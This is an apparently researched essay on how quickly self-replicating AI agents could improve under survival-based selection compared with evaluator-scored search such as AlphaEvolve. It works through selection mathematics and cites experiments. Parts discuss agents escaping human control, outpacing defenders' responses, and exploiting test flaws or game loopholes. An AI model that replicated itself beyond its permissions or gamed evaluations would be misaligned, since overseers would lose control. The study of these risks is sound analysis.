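# Survival signals and evaluator scores as drivers of improvement in self-replicating AI agents

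## What it means for copies of an AI agent to be selected

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can start a working copy of itself, which can then start more copies. If the copies differ from one another and pass on their differences, the population can change by natural selection, as bacteria do, without anyone choosing the changes. How quickly the population would improve depends largely on how much information each round of survival and copying provides about which differences help.

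A few text files shape most of what an agent does when it is built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on top of a language model. One of these files, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, values and manner of communicating, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. A developer could add a line to that file telling the agent to check its results before it reports a task as done. To find out whether the line helps, the developer can run the old and new versions on 200 test tasks and compare the pass rates within minutes. If nobody runs a test and the agent copies itself, with the new line in only some of the copies, one kind may outnumber the other after a month. But the month shows only whether each copy is still running, and an unpaid hosting bill or a provider's outage can determine that as easily as the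 new line can.

### What varies and what a copy inherits

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population changes when all three hold. Lewontin did not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission would work as well as genes. By the same reasoning, so would copying a text file. He did not require scarcity either. If one bacterial strain divides sooner than another, the two are under selection even when they have more broth than they can use.

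The fitness of a variant is the average number of viable copies it leaves. Its selection coefficient, s, measures its advantage over a rival. At s = 0.2, it leaves 20% more surviving copies per generation than the rival does. Both numbers depend on the environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which strands of RNA multiplied in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. Chance differences in survival and copying also change how common each variant is. Biologists call this drift, and it is the only source of change when the variants are equally fit.

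The word "viable" in the definition of fitness matters because an agent can replicate quickly and still leave offspring that cannot replicate. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that output a "genome", a string that is both the program that trains their offspring and the text the offspring learn. In one early run, he chose each generation's parents with probability proportional to how fast they replicated. A mutant that was fast because it barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out one generation later.

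*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the parts of an AI agent that can vary into the model, the context (instructions and long-term memory), the tools and the architecture. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want risk assessors to check which parts persist and are inherited, and they list prompts, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), tools, code and policies. The code, prompts, tools and memory files around the language model make up the agent's harness. The inherited part can be very small. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent like OpenClaw need only copy a few text files, though it then relies more on outside resources, above all on a language model that someone else runs.

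The weights, the numbers that training has set inside the model, are a poor starting point for Darwinian evolution because software copies a file exactly. If a thousand copies run the same weights in the same harness and six hundred survive the month, the survivors carry nothing that the others lacked, so the next generation will be no better. The copies will still behave differently, since language models choose their words partly at random, but a copy passes on such differences only if it writes something into a memory file that its own copies receive. Hintze concludes that a model that replicates by copying its own weight file does not evolve. If two different models competed, selection could favour one of them, but the process would stop once the weaker had disappeared because no variation would remain.

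Continued change therefore needs a variation operator, which is whatever produces the changed copy, such as a random mutation, a sampling error or a language model asked to rewrite something. The choice of operator determines how many changed copies work at all. Hintze's first genome was almost entirely program code. Over three generations, 17 of 60 offspring were altered, and none of the 17 could reproduce. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, instead had a language model rewrite system prompts, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any task. Their experiment produced 1,751 evolved prompts, and every agent still submitted an answer in every round. A plain-language prompt can still work after rewording that would break a program. A language model can also make changes toward a goal, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological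 Research in Hungary expects evolvable AI to improve by design instead of relying on chance for useful mutations.

### Four properties of feedback

Describing feedback as rich or sparse combines four properties that can vary separately. Frequency is how many readings a variant gets in a given time. Delay is the time between a change and the first reading that reflects it. Noise is how much the readings of two identical agents differ by chance. Resolution is the smallest difference one reading could show without noise.

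An evaluator is a program that runs a candidate and returns a score. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on evaluators. In both systems, a language model proposes programs and the search keeps the ones that score well. A score is dense if every candidate gets one, it arrives soon after the candidate is made, and it reflects small differences between candidates. At the opposite extreme is the survival signal, which records only whether an agent lasted and left copies. Benchmarks and account balances fall between the two, and their position depends on which of these three properties is compared.

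| Feedback | How often | How late | How noisy | How finely it ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic evaluator with a fixed check | Every candidate | Usually seconds to hours | Little or none: the same result gets the same score | Finely, if the score is a number and not just pass or fail |
| Benchmark with random variation | Every candidate that someone pays to test | Minutes to hours | Moderate, and lower with more tasks | In steps of one task |
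| Account balance | Every payment or charge | From one transaction to a billing period | High over a few transactions | Finely, in units of money |
| Bare survival | One death per copy, and each new copy | A lifetime or a generation | High: accidents remove good and bad variants alike | Coarsely: running or gone, and the number of copies left |

Even the developer's test in the opening case can miss small improvements. If an agent passes about half of 200 independent tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 5. An instruction that raises the true pass rate by 2 points would usually be hard to distinguish from chance. To detect it at two standard errors, the developer would need about 5,000 tasks for each version, or a test that runs both versions on the same tasks, which cancels part of the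 noise.

In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, account balances gave more detailed information about agents' performance than bankruptcies did. Each of twenty agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every correct answer to an arithmetic problem. In one version a wrong answer brought a penalty of 500, so three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 37% of the time, the average at the start, has about a one in four chance of going bankrupt this way in its first three rounds. The chance is one in a thousand for an agent that is right 90% of the time and about one in 4,600 for one that is right 94% of the time. Early bankruptcies therefore separate bad prompts from good ones, but almost never separate good prompts from slightly better ones. All twenty balances changed every round, while an average of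 only 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt in this version and 1.99 in another that charged for computing. The researchers also drew new parents from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, so selection depended on differences in profit as well as on bankruptcy. If every solvent agent had been equally likely to become a parent, selection would have depended on bankruptcy alone.

Improving one property does not make up for weakness in another. A lineage with a thousand copies gets a thousand survival readings in a month and can average out many accidents, but the readings still take a month, and someone or something has to pay for a thousand agents during that time. A finer scale does not help when chance moves the readings by more than the differences being measured.

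Fast, precise feedback can also measure the wrong thing. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to show that when the evaluation target is wrong, generating and testing more variants only brings a population to the wrong behaviour sooner. In their model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

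### What would count as a useful rate

Lo and Zhao define the speed of adaptation in terms of growth regret, the expected log growth that a lineage loses in each generation by not behaving in the best way for its environment. The adaptation time is the number of generations a population needs to bring growth regret below a chosen threshold after the environment changes. The adaptation rate is the exponential rate at which growth regret shrinks in the long run.

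Both measures count generations, which differ enormously in length, so agents that improve equally per generation can improve at very different rates per month. An agent's generation time is the average time from its start to the start of its copies. One of Hintze's lineages of tiny agents evolved a perfect controller for a simple block-catching game in 107 generations, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. Hintze also tried to copy a small pre-trained model by having it teach a newly built one, and a single child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip. At that pace, 107 generations would take seven months, even with only one child in each. The child also recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks.

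Cost should be measured separately, as the gain per dollar: the improvement divided by the cost of running all the copies, including the ones that failed. The developer with a test suite needs a few minutes of computing to test each candidate. Under a survival signal, the cost includes running every copy for as long as it survives, and in an open environment the agents have to find the money or the computing themselves.

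Improvement per month or per dollar means little unless it is compared with what else is changing. An agent that rents its language model can improve without any selection by switching to a stronger model when one is released. Selection among copies matters to the extent that it adds to that gain. Each release may also undo some of what selection achieved, because an instruction that made up for a weakness in the old model can be unhelpful in the new one. Defenders change the environment too, by closing off whatever a successful variant depended on. If a population needs eight one-month generations to adapt and defenders respond every three months, it keeps adapting to conditions that no longer exist. A useful rate is therefore one at which the lineage gains more per month and per dollar than it would by only switching models, and does so before the defenders' next response cancels the advantage.

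### Persistence and general capability

A lineage gets better at persisting when its members last longer or leave more copies in a particular environment. It becomes more capable in general when its members succeed at a wider range of tasks, including ones their survival never depended on. Rana and Singh draw a similar distinction between the questions "How capable is this model?" and "Can this system become a lineage?"

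When the simulated market charged agents for every output token (a word or part of one) and ignored errors, they went from 309 tokens per task to 160 over 25 rounds. They became better at staying solvent, but their accuracy at arithmetic fell from 37% to 10%. When the market fined agents for errors, accuracy rose to 94%. The model's weights were the same in both markets, so the evolved prompts, with instructions such as to work step by step, drew out an ability the model already had. Selection may not explain all of that rise. In a control group where agents were removed at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, this change was not statistically distinguishable from chance, but it may reflect a tendency of the model that rewrote the prompts.

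Hintze observed the replicator itself losing capabilities. He selected one lineage for its ability to copy itself accurately with little computing, and the computing needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates one piece of text to another, because a model can copy a fixed genome without one. Another lineage carried 100 facts that did not affect selection, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them.

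Selection for survival can still produce skill when staying alive requires it. In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) placed small neural networks in video games and robot simulations with no reward except continued existence. In Pong, the survivors found a paddle position from which the rally never ended, and in Space Invaders they left the last alien alive, since winning would have ended both the game and their lives. But in a simulation where a running robot gained energy only by moving forward, the survivors learned a gait competitive with one from reinforcement learning, which trains on an explicit reward. Presumably, an agent that had to do varied and carefully checked work to survive would face pressure on many abilities at once, while one that needed only cheap hosting would not.

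### Who controls reproduction

*Evolvable AI* (Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, 2026; abstract reprinted by The Living Library) distinguishes two settings for the evolution of AI systems. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

The developer's test suite belongs to the first scenario and the unattended month to the second, but the scenario does not determine the type of feedback. Schmidgall and Hays set every condition for death in their simulations but gave their networks only a survival signal. Agents in an open market, by contrast, could read their balances every day.

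How fast capable agents would improve if survival alone sorted them is an open question. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) dispute the philosopher Maarten Boudry's view that they overstate how close such evolution is. The mathematics of selection can narrow the range of possible rates, and scored search shows how many evaluations an improvement takes when feedback is close to ideal. Researchers can remove the score and study the effect of survival alone in digital organisms and small populations of language models, but only in artificial worlds. Pathogens, livestock and feral animals provide a much longer record, but their variation comes from random mutation rather than from a model that can reason about its changes. Observations of agents in open environments and tests of whether they can replicate bear on the more basic question of whether any population outside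 the laboratory yet copies itself, with inherited differences, often enough to have a rate of improvement.

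## How much selection can learn from survival: the mathematics

### Bits in a death or a survival

Information theory counts information in bits, and one bit settles a question that has two equally likely answers. If an agent survives with probability p, an observer who sees whether it survived gains on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. The value is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. Rare survival yields little because anyone who predicted that every copy would die would almost always be right.

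Another limit applies when selection keeps one candidate out of k. Identifying the winner takes log₂ k bits, so keeping one of eight yields at most 3 bits. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, applied this to mammals. If a couple has 16 children and only two reproduce, that is 3 bits of selection. He put the usual figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, divided among all the genetic variants under selection in the population.

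Accidents use up most of either allowance. For example, suppose that each agent in a population makes ten copies and that 10% of them survive to make copies of their own, so each agent replaces itself on average. A new line in an instruction file raises survival to 12%. This gives s = 0.2, a large advantage by biological standards.

If half of all copies carry the line, a copy that survives has a 54.5% chance of being a carrier, and a copy that dies has a 49.4% chance. On average, seeing whether a copy survived gives an observer about 0.0007 bits of information about whether it carried the line. The outcome contains 0.5 bits in total, so nearly all of that information reflects outages, unpaid bills and other luck.

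A score can provide much more information than survival, depending on its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of true quality among the candidates divided by the variance of the measurement error. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, one score provides ½ log₂ (1 + ratio) bits about a candidate's quality. A poor score with a ratio of 1 provides 0.5 bits, and a good one with a ratio of 100 provides 3.3. Survival in the example has a ratio of about 0.001, because the variance between the two variants' survival rates is 0.0001 and the variance from accidents is about 0.098. One poor score therefore provides as much information as nearly 700 observations of whether an agent survived.

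### One improvement from its first copy to its last

Suppose the copies of one variant survive at a rate of 10% and those of another at 12%. With n copies of each variant, the variance of the difference between the two observed survival rates is (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88)/n, or 0.1956/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.02 equal to 2.8 × √(0.1956/n) gives about 3,800 copies of each variant, which would take about 380 agents of each kind at ten copies per agent.

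Selection needs no such test, because an advantage compounds whether or not anyone has noticed it. But the new line starts in a single agent, and bad luck can end it there. The chance that all ten of that agent's copies die is 0.88 to the tenth power, or 28%. Later generations run the same risk while carriers are few. If x is the probability that the whole line of descent eventually dies out, then

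x = (0.88 + 0.12x)¹⁰

because each of the ten copies either dies at once, with probability 0.88, or survives and founds a line that dies out later. The solution is x = 0.66. A change that improves survival by a fifth still disappears about two times in three.

When the line escapes this early loss, its share of the population, q, changes by about s × q × (1 − q) per generation. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, showed that this equation holds under a wide range of circumstances. They also argued that a realistic model of one substitution after another has to keep the total population nearly constant, so assume that the environment supports N = 1,000 agents. According to the equation, the odds q/(1 − q) grow by a factor of e^s each generation. For the line to go from one agent to all but one, the odds have to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N².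 That takes

(2/s) ln N = 10 × 6.9 = 69 generations.

With an increase of exactly 20% per generation, the answer is 76 generations. The population seems to change little for most of the early period, as carriers need about 24 generations to reach a tenth of it and 35 to reach half.

An advantage of s = 0.02 would raise survival from 10% to only 10.2%. The same steps give these results:

| | s = 0.2 | s = 0.02 |
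| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of each variant for the statistical test | 3,800 | 356,000 |
| Chance that a new mutant escapes early loss | 34% | 4% |
| Generations to spread through 1,000 agents | 69 | 691 |
| Time with one-day generations | Ten weeks | 1.9 years |
| Time with thirty-day generations | 5.7 years | 57 years |

Generation time matters as much as the size of the advantage. If defenders respond every three months, the larger improvement can finish spreading among agents with one-day generations before the next response. Agents with thirty-day generations will have had only three generations by then, and the founder's line will have 1.7 members on average.

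The wait for a useful mutation adds to this time. Suppose that one surviving copy in 10,000 carries a new change with an advantage of s = 0.2. A population of 1,000 produces such a copy every ten generations, but most of these lines die out, so the wait for one that lasts is about 29 generations. If the advantage is only s = 0.02, the wait is about 230 generations. A language model that proposes better changes than random mutation would shorten the wait, but a given change would spread no faster.

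Selection also uses far more copies than the test does. Over 69 generations, 1,000 agents make about 690,000 copies, some ninety times the number in the statistician's two samples. Once about 380 agents carried the new variant, a person who could label the copies, count the survivors of each variant and delete the weaker one would need only one generation. The survival data would be the same in both cases. Without that person, the better variant has to displace its rival by outgrowing it, and each generation of growth requires more copies.

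### When drift hides an advantage

Chance keeps changing the carriers' share even after the line has escaped early loss. In one generation, this drift shifts a share of 50% by a standard deviation of about √(0.25/N), or 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 agents. Selection shifts the same share by s/4, which is 5 points at s = 0.2 and half a point at s = 0.02. The smaller advantage can still prevail because the effects of selection add up over generations, while random shifts in both directions partly cancel, so their net effect grows only with the square root of the number of generations.

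Drift limits how long selection can act. Chance alone removes one of two equally fit variants within on the order of N generations, whereas an advantage of s needs about 1/s generations to make much difference. If s is well below 1/N, one variant usually disappears before the advantage can matter.

The standard formula for the probability that a single mutant takes over a population is (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)), where N is the population size and s is the mutant's relative survival advantage. With 1,000 agents, a mutant with no advantage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. At s = 0.001, which raises survival from 10% to 10.01%, the chance is 2.3 in 1,000. At s = 0.0001 it is 1.1 in 1,000, barely higher than with no advantage.

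The number of agents can overstate N. If 1,000 agents run in 20 hosting accounts, each account holds the descendants of one agent, and suspending an account stops all its agents at once, chance acts almost as though the population had 20 members. Advantages below about 5% then have little effect. The same arithmetic applies in conservation biology, where Nunney recommends linking small populations into one large one, which could adapt even if the isolated populations could not.

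Larger populations can therefore select for smaller improvements, and they also produce more mutations, but they do not make any one improvement spread faster. With a million agents, the border is near one part in a million, and the change with s = 0.2 takes 138 generations to spread from its first carrier instead of 69.

### Noise and the breeder's equation

Animal breeders have long had to predict how much a herd will improve when they choose parents by an imperfect measurement. The breeder's equation gives the answer as

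R = h² × S.

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average in the measured trait exceeds the population's. The heritability h² is the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from differences the offspring inherit. R is the resulting rise in the next generation's average.

Survival itself can be the trait, with a value of 1 for a copy that survives and 0 for one that dies. When half the copies carry the helpful line, average survival is 0.11. Every parent of the next generation is a survivor, so S = 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. Although S is large, the heritable variance is only 0.0001 out of a total of 0.098, so h² is about 0.001. The response is therefore 0.0009, which raises average survival from 11% to 11.09%. If the same number of parents were picked by a noise-free score, all of them could be carriers, and average survival would reach 12% in one generation, a response eleven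 times as large with the same number of deaths.

When a population has many variants whose differences follow a normal distribution, the equation becomes R = i × h × σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the heritable differences, and i depends only on the fraction that breeders keep. The value of i is 0.8 for the best half and about 1.75 for the best tenth. Noise lowers h, the square root of the heritability. If the noise has the same variance as the heritable differences, the response is 71% of its noise-free value. The response falls to 32% if the noise variance is nine times as large, and to about 3% if it is 999 times as large, which is close to the ratio for survival in the example.

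A designer can reduce noise by repeating a test and averaging the results, for any candidate worth the computation. Each copy dies only once, so averaging over survival requires many copies of the same variant and someone to count them. The breeder in the earlier comparison met both requirements, but an unattended population does not.

### Published speed limits

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the best-known limit on the rate of evolution. He counted selective deaths, which occur because an organism carries the inferior of two gene variants. He found that replacing one variant with the other often takes a total of about 30 times as many selective deaths as there are organisms in a generation. Unless selection is very intense, this total barely depends on its strength, because a larger advantage causes more selective deaths per generation but over fewer generations. Haldane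 assumed that a population could withstand losing about 10% of each generation in this way. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gave him a rate of one replacement per 300 generations. In *Extension of the Haldane-Muller principle of mutation load*, Ishii and Matsuda explain his reasoning that a higher rate would cause more selective deaths per generation than a population could withstand.

The same calculation gives fewer selective deaths for the agents, because they have no second set of genes to hide a variant's effects. Spreading a change from one agent to all of them takes ln N, or 6.9, times the population in deaths. Over 69 generations that averages 10% of the population per generation, which happens to match Haldane's allowance. At s = 0.02, the same total is spread over ten times as many generations.

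Haldane did not base the 10% on a measurement, and the mathematics does not require it. In the example, 90% of copies die anyway. If more of those deaths depended on the inherited files and fewer on accidents, substitution could speed up without increasing mortality.

Joseph Felsenstein reinterpreted the cost, arguing that it arises when the environment deteriorates and a population has to replace variants that used to work. A helpful mutation in an unchanging environment imposes no cost and even leaves the population better able to bear one. In his account, a population whose environment changes too fast goes extinct rather than slowing its rate of substitution. For self-replicating agents, a provider's new rules or a defender's patch would be this kind of change, but a new way to save computing would not.

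Motoo Kimura converted Haldane's cost into bits. As Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, derived it, a population gains information at a rate of

H = L/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation,

where L is the reduction in the population's growth rate that comes from replacing old variants. He estimated L at 0.199, using Haldane's rate of one substitution per 300 generations and an assumption that evolution keeps the total burden of selection and harmful mutation as low as possible. The result was 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, put the total since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago, at around 100 million bits. That number rests on Haldane's, so it cannot serve as independent support for it.

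In these terms, the population gains log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, when the helpful line grows from one agent in 1,000 to all of them. While the line spreads, the population gains about 0.14 bits per generation at s = 0.2 and 0.014 bits at s = 0.02.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), R. P. Worden similarly concluded that the rate at which information in an organism's traits can increase depends on the selection pressure on those traits, and is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. Worden allowed for sexual reproduction, and according to a summary on LessWrong, his limit applies to the species as a whole, so additional couples do not raise it. The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that the limit grows with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that some organisms face enormous pressure. Software could certainly overproduce copies on that scale, but each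 extra bit would require twice as many copies per survivor. An agent that made 1,000 copies instead of ten, with one survivor each time, would raise the limit from 3.3 bits to 10, and only if survival depended on quality rather than luck.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives the most general of these limits, and also the loosest. It defines information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of outcomes from what mutation and drift alone would produce. It proves that a population of N members without sexual reproduction gains at most N × C bits per generation. C measures how much fitness varies among the members and is close to V/(2 ln 2) when selection is weak, where V is the variance in relative fitness. If agents leave one surviving copy on average and never more than ten, C is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which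 is also the limit for keeping one agent in ten. A population of 1,000 such agents can therefore gain at most about 3,300 bits per generation.

The factor of N applies only when selection on each change is weak. Hledík and colleagues show that when selection is strong, most of C goes toward speeding up a variant's spread and little toward changing which variant eventually takes over. In the extreme case, where only carriers can reproduce, the gain falls to one bit per unit of C. They attribute the stricter limits of Kimura and Worden to the deterministic models both used, which leave out the drift that weak selection has to overcome.

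Under their formula for the fate of a single mutation, the change in the example yields 2.5 bits on average at s = 0.2, including cases where it dies out, while the bound allows roughly 50. At s = 0.02 it yields 0.17 bits out of about 0.6. The stronger advantage produces more information in total but a much smaller share of what the variation in fitness allows.

How much this loosens the old limits depends on conditions that few populations meet. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population with an effective size of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness could accumulate information equal to a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. That rate, some 600 bits per generation, is about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate. They add that this accumulation probably did not happen, because some selection was strong and some reversed earlier gains.

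Fast genetic change need not mean fast improvement either. Kimura estimated in 1968 that mammals had substituted about one nucleotide pair every two years, far more often than Haldane's limit seemed to permit. He concluded that most of these substitutions were neutral and had spread by drift. A population of agents could likewise accumulate rewritten prompts quickly without improving.

### Many changes at once

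A slow rate for one change would matter less if a population could improve in hundreds of ways at once. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of only 40 individuals, each with 1,000 sites that could hold a better or a worse version. The better version gave an advantage of 1%, which is below the drift threshold of 1/40, or 2.5%. Selection therefore had little control over any one site and maintained only 0.088 bits there, equivalent to having the better version about 67% of the time instead of 50%. But the total across all 1,000 sites was 88 bits.

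The individuals in that simulation mixed their genomes freely, but agents that only copy themselves cannot combine improvements from separate lineages. Suppose one agent acquires a line that helps it check its work and another acquires a line that reduces the computing it uses. Both families grow at the expense of the other agents and then compete with each other. The population gets both benefits only if one of the lines arises again in an agent that already has the other. A larger supply of mutations mostly increases this competition.

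Copying errors also limit how much information such populations can maintain. Hledík and colleagues cite a result by Chris Watkins that a population without recombination cannot maintain more than about ln(N)/μ bits, however strong selection is, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per site. With 1,000 agents and a 1% chance that each inherited item changes in copying, the limit is around 690 bits, each equivalent to one yes-or-no choice. Software can bring μ close to zero by copying files exactly, but then no new variants appear. A rewriting model that changes only a few items in each copy would ease this constraint considerably.

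So the reply about parallel changes has force, but most of it depends on recombination.

### Recombination

The physicist David MacKay modeled fitness as the number of correct sites in a genome of G sites. In his model, a population can gain up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone and on the order of √G bits per generation with recombination.

The gain from selection depends on how much the offspring differ. With 10,000 sites, each correct half the time, the number of correct sites has a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites, in one generation. Mixing the parents' genomes then restores most of the spread, so the next round can bring a similar gain. If the survivors were only copied, the population would use up its variation, and further gains would depend on new mutations.

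MacKay's figure assumes that the better individuals survive. If chance accounts for 99.9% of the variance in whatever decides survival, h is 0.032 and the gain drops from 40 sites to about 1.3. Recombination increases the variation that selection can act on but does not make each death more informative.

Worden objected instead that fitness in MacKay's model is strictly additive, meaning that a correct site is worth the same whatever the other sites hold. He considered this so unrealistic that the result had no bearing on living things. Yudkowsky, by contrast, added a note to his essay acknowledging that simulations had not matched the limit he had described. Both can be right about their own cases, since the gain depends on whether the pieces still work after mixing.

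Agents could recombine by reading one another's instruction files or merging their collections of tools, and could do so more selectively than animals do. Some pieces would have nearly additive effects. For example, a tool that reads spreadsheets and a reminder to save work probably help independently. But an instruction to answer in one sentence would interfere with an instruction to show every step of the reasoning, even if each had helped the agent it came from. Hledík and colleagues note that recombination can be a disadvantage when adaptation depends on particular combinations. In their simulations, very strong selection also made recombination ineffective by removing the variation it would have mixed.

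Recombination raises the limit for populations that exchange modules, perhaps by a large factor. The 69 generations in the worked example are therefore a fair estimate for one change only in a population that copies without exchanging modules.

### Survival as a measure of fitness

Survival and copying have one advantage over any score because fitness consists of them. An agent may pass a benchmark by exploiting a flaw in the test, but it cannot leave many descendants in an environment where it is unfit. Lo and Zhao used their model to show the danger of a wrong target, which natural selection avoids because it has no separate target.

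But one agent's survival is a single draw from the probabilities that make up its fitness, so it is an unbiased but noisy signal. The breeder's equation shows when a biased signal with less noise works better. If people select on a score, the response in fitness is i × r × h × σ, where h is now that of the score and r is the correlation between the heritable differences in the score and those in fitness. If the score has negligible noise, its h is close to 1 and the response is about i × r × σ. Selecting the same fraction directly on survival gives i × h × σ, where h is that of survival. Selecting on the low-noise score therefore improves fitness faster whenever r is greater than the h of survival.

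In the example, h is about 0.03. Selecting on a precise benchmark with a correlation of only 0.1 to an agent's fitness would therefore improve fitness about three times as fast as selecting on survival, at least at first. With a correlation of 0.5, improvement would be about sixteen times as fast.

The score's advantage can shrink as selection continues. Agents that score well for reasons unrelated to survival become common, so the score's correlation with survival falls. It may turn negative, and then further selection on the score makes the population less fit. Selecting on survival avoids this problem, although survival reflects only the conditions in which the agents lived. A breeder could score thousands of candidates, release the best into the environment and check whether the score still predicts their survival. The 3,800 copies needed for the statistical test are manageable here because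 they can all run in the same generation.

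## Evolutionary search with automatic scores: evaluations used and results obtained

With a precise score, an evolutionary search can select the next parents as soon as candidates are scored, without waiting to see which survive. Several research groups have built systems that evolve computer programs this way. Their results show how many evaluations an improvement takes and how much human work is needed to get such precise feedback.

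### One round of the search

Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. To use AlphaEvolve, she supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, 2026). The starting program can be crude; for example, it might give every circle the same tiny radius. The evaluation function runs a program, rejects the result if any circles overlap, and otherwise returns the sum of the radii.

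Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The controller takes a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model replies with a change to the parent, usually a passage of code to find and another to put in its place.
4. The controller applies the change, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
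5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores and can become parents themselves.

The evaluator can work in stages. It runs each new program on small or easy tests first, and only programs that do well go on to the tests that need more compute, so a program that crashes uses almost none.

If the controller always took the highest-scoring program as the parent, near-copies of it would soon fill the database. AlphaEvolve draws on two methods to keep the programs varied. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange good programs. A MAP-Elites archive sorts programs by some property other than the score and keeps the best program in each category. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. A short program with a mediocre score can then still be chosen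 as a parent if no other short program scores higher.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaEvolve as the successor to FunSearch. Google DeepMind (2025) dates to 2023 its first demonstration that functions written by a language model could help discover something new and provably correct about an open scientific problem. FunSearch's discoveries included new solutions to the cap set problem, a question about sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins, according to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

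| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Time for one evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips if needed |
| Metrics | One | Several at once |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Benefits from the strongest available |
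| Information in the prompt | Previous solutions only | Extensive context and feedback |

The number of samples fell about a thousandfold, but the model, the prompt and the unit of evolution all changed together, so we cannot tell which of them was responsible. The total computing did not necessarily fall by the same factor. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on evaluating one candidate. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours, while a million FunSearch candidates at the full 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 processor-hours. Most searches use far less computing than either figure, but a better language model can make long evaluations practical as well as reducing the computing a search needs.

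Long evaluations also slow the search down unless many machines share the work. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results came from a program 15 mutations away from its starting point. If evaluating each mutation had taken 100 hours on a single machine, those 15 evaluations alone would have taken two months. With each evaluation spread over 100 machines, they would have taken 15 hours.

That result concerned the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that found a method using 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The number of multiplications is a coarse score because it changes only in whole steps, so Novikov and colleagues ran each program from many random starting points and also scored the share of starts that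 reached its lowest number. A program that reached 49 more reliably than its parent could then rank above it before any program reached 48.

The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems, matching the best known results on most and improving several. They found the system good at combining standard ideas that nobody had had time to combine, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

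On most of these problems, the search tested far more candidates than the model sampled. Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for a construction, instead of programs that write one down. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and in that time it can test millions of possibilities. A thousand such programs could test billions. This is possible because a computer can check a set of circles or a graph in a tiny fraction of a second, far faster than any agent can test a business plan.

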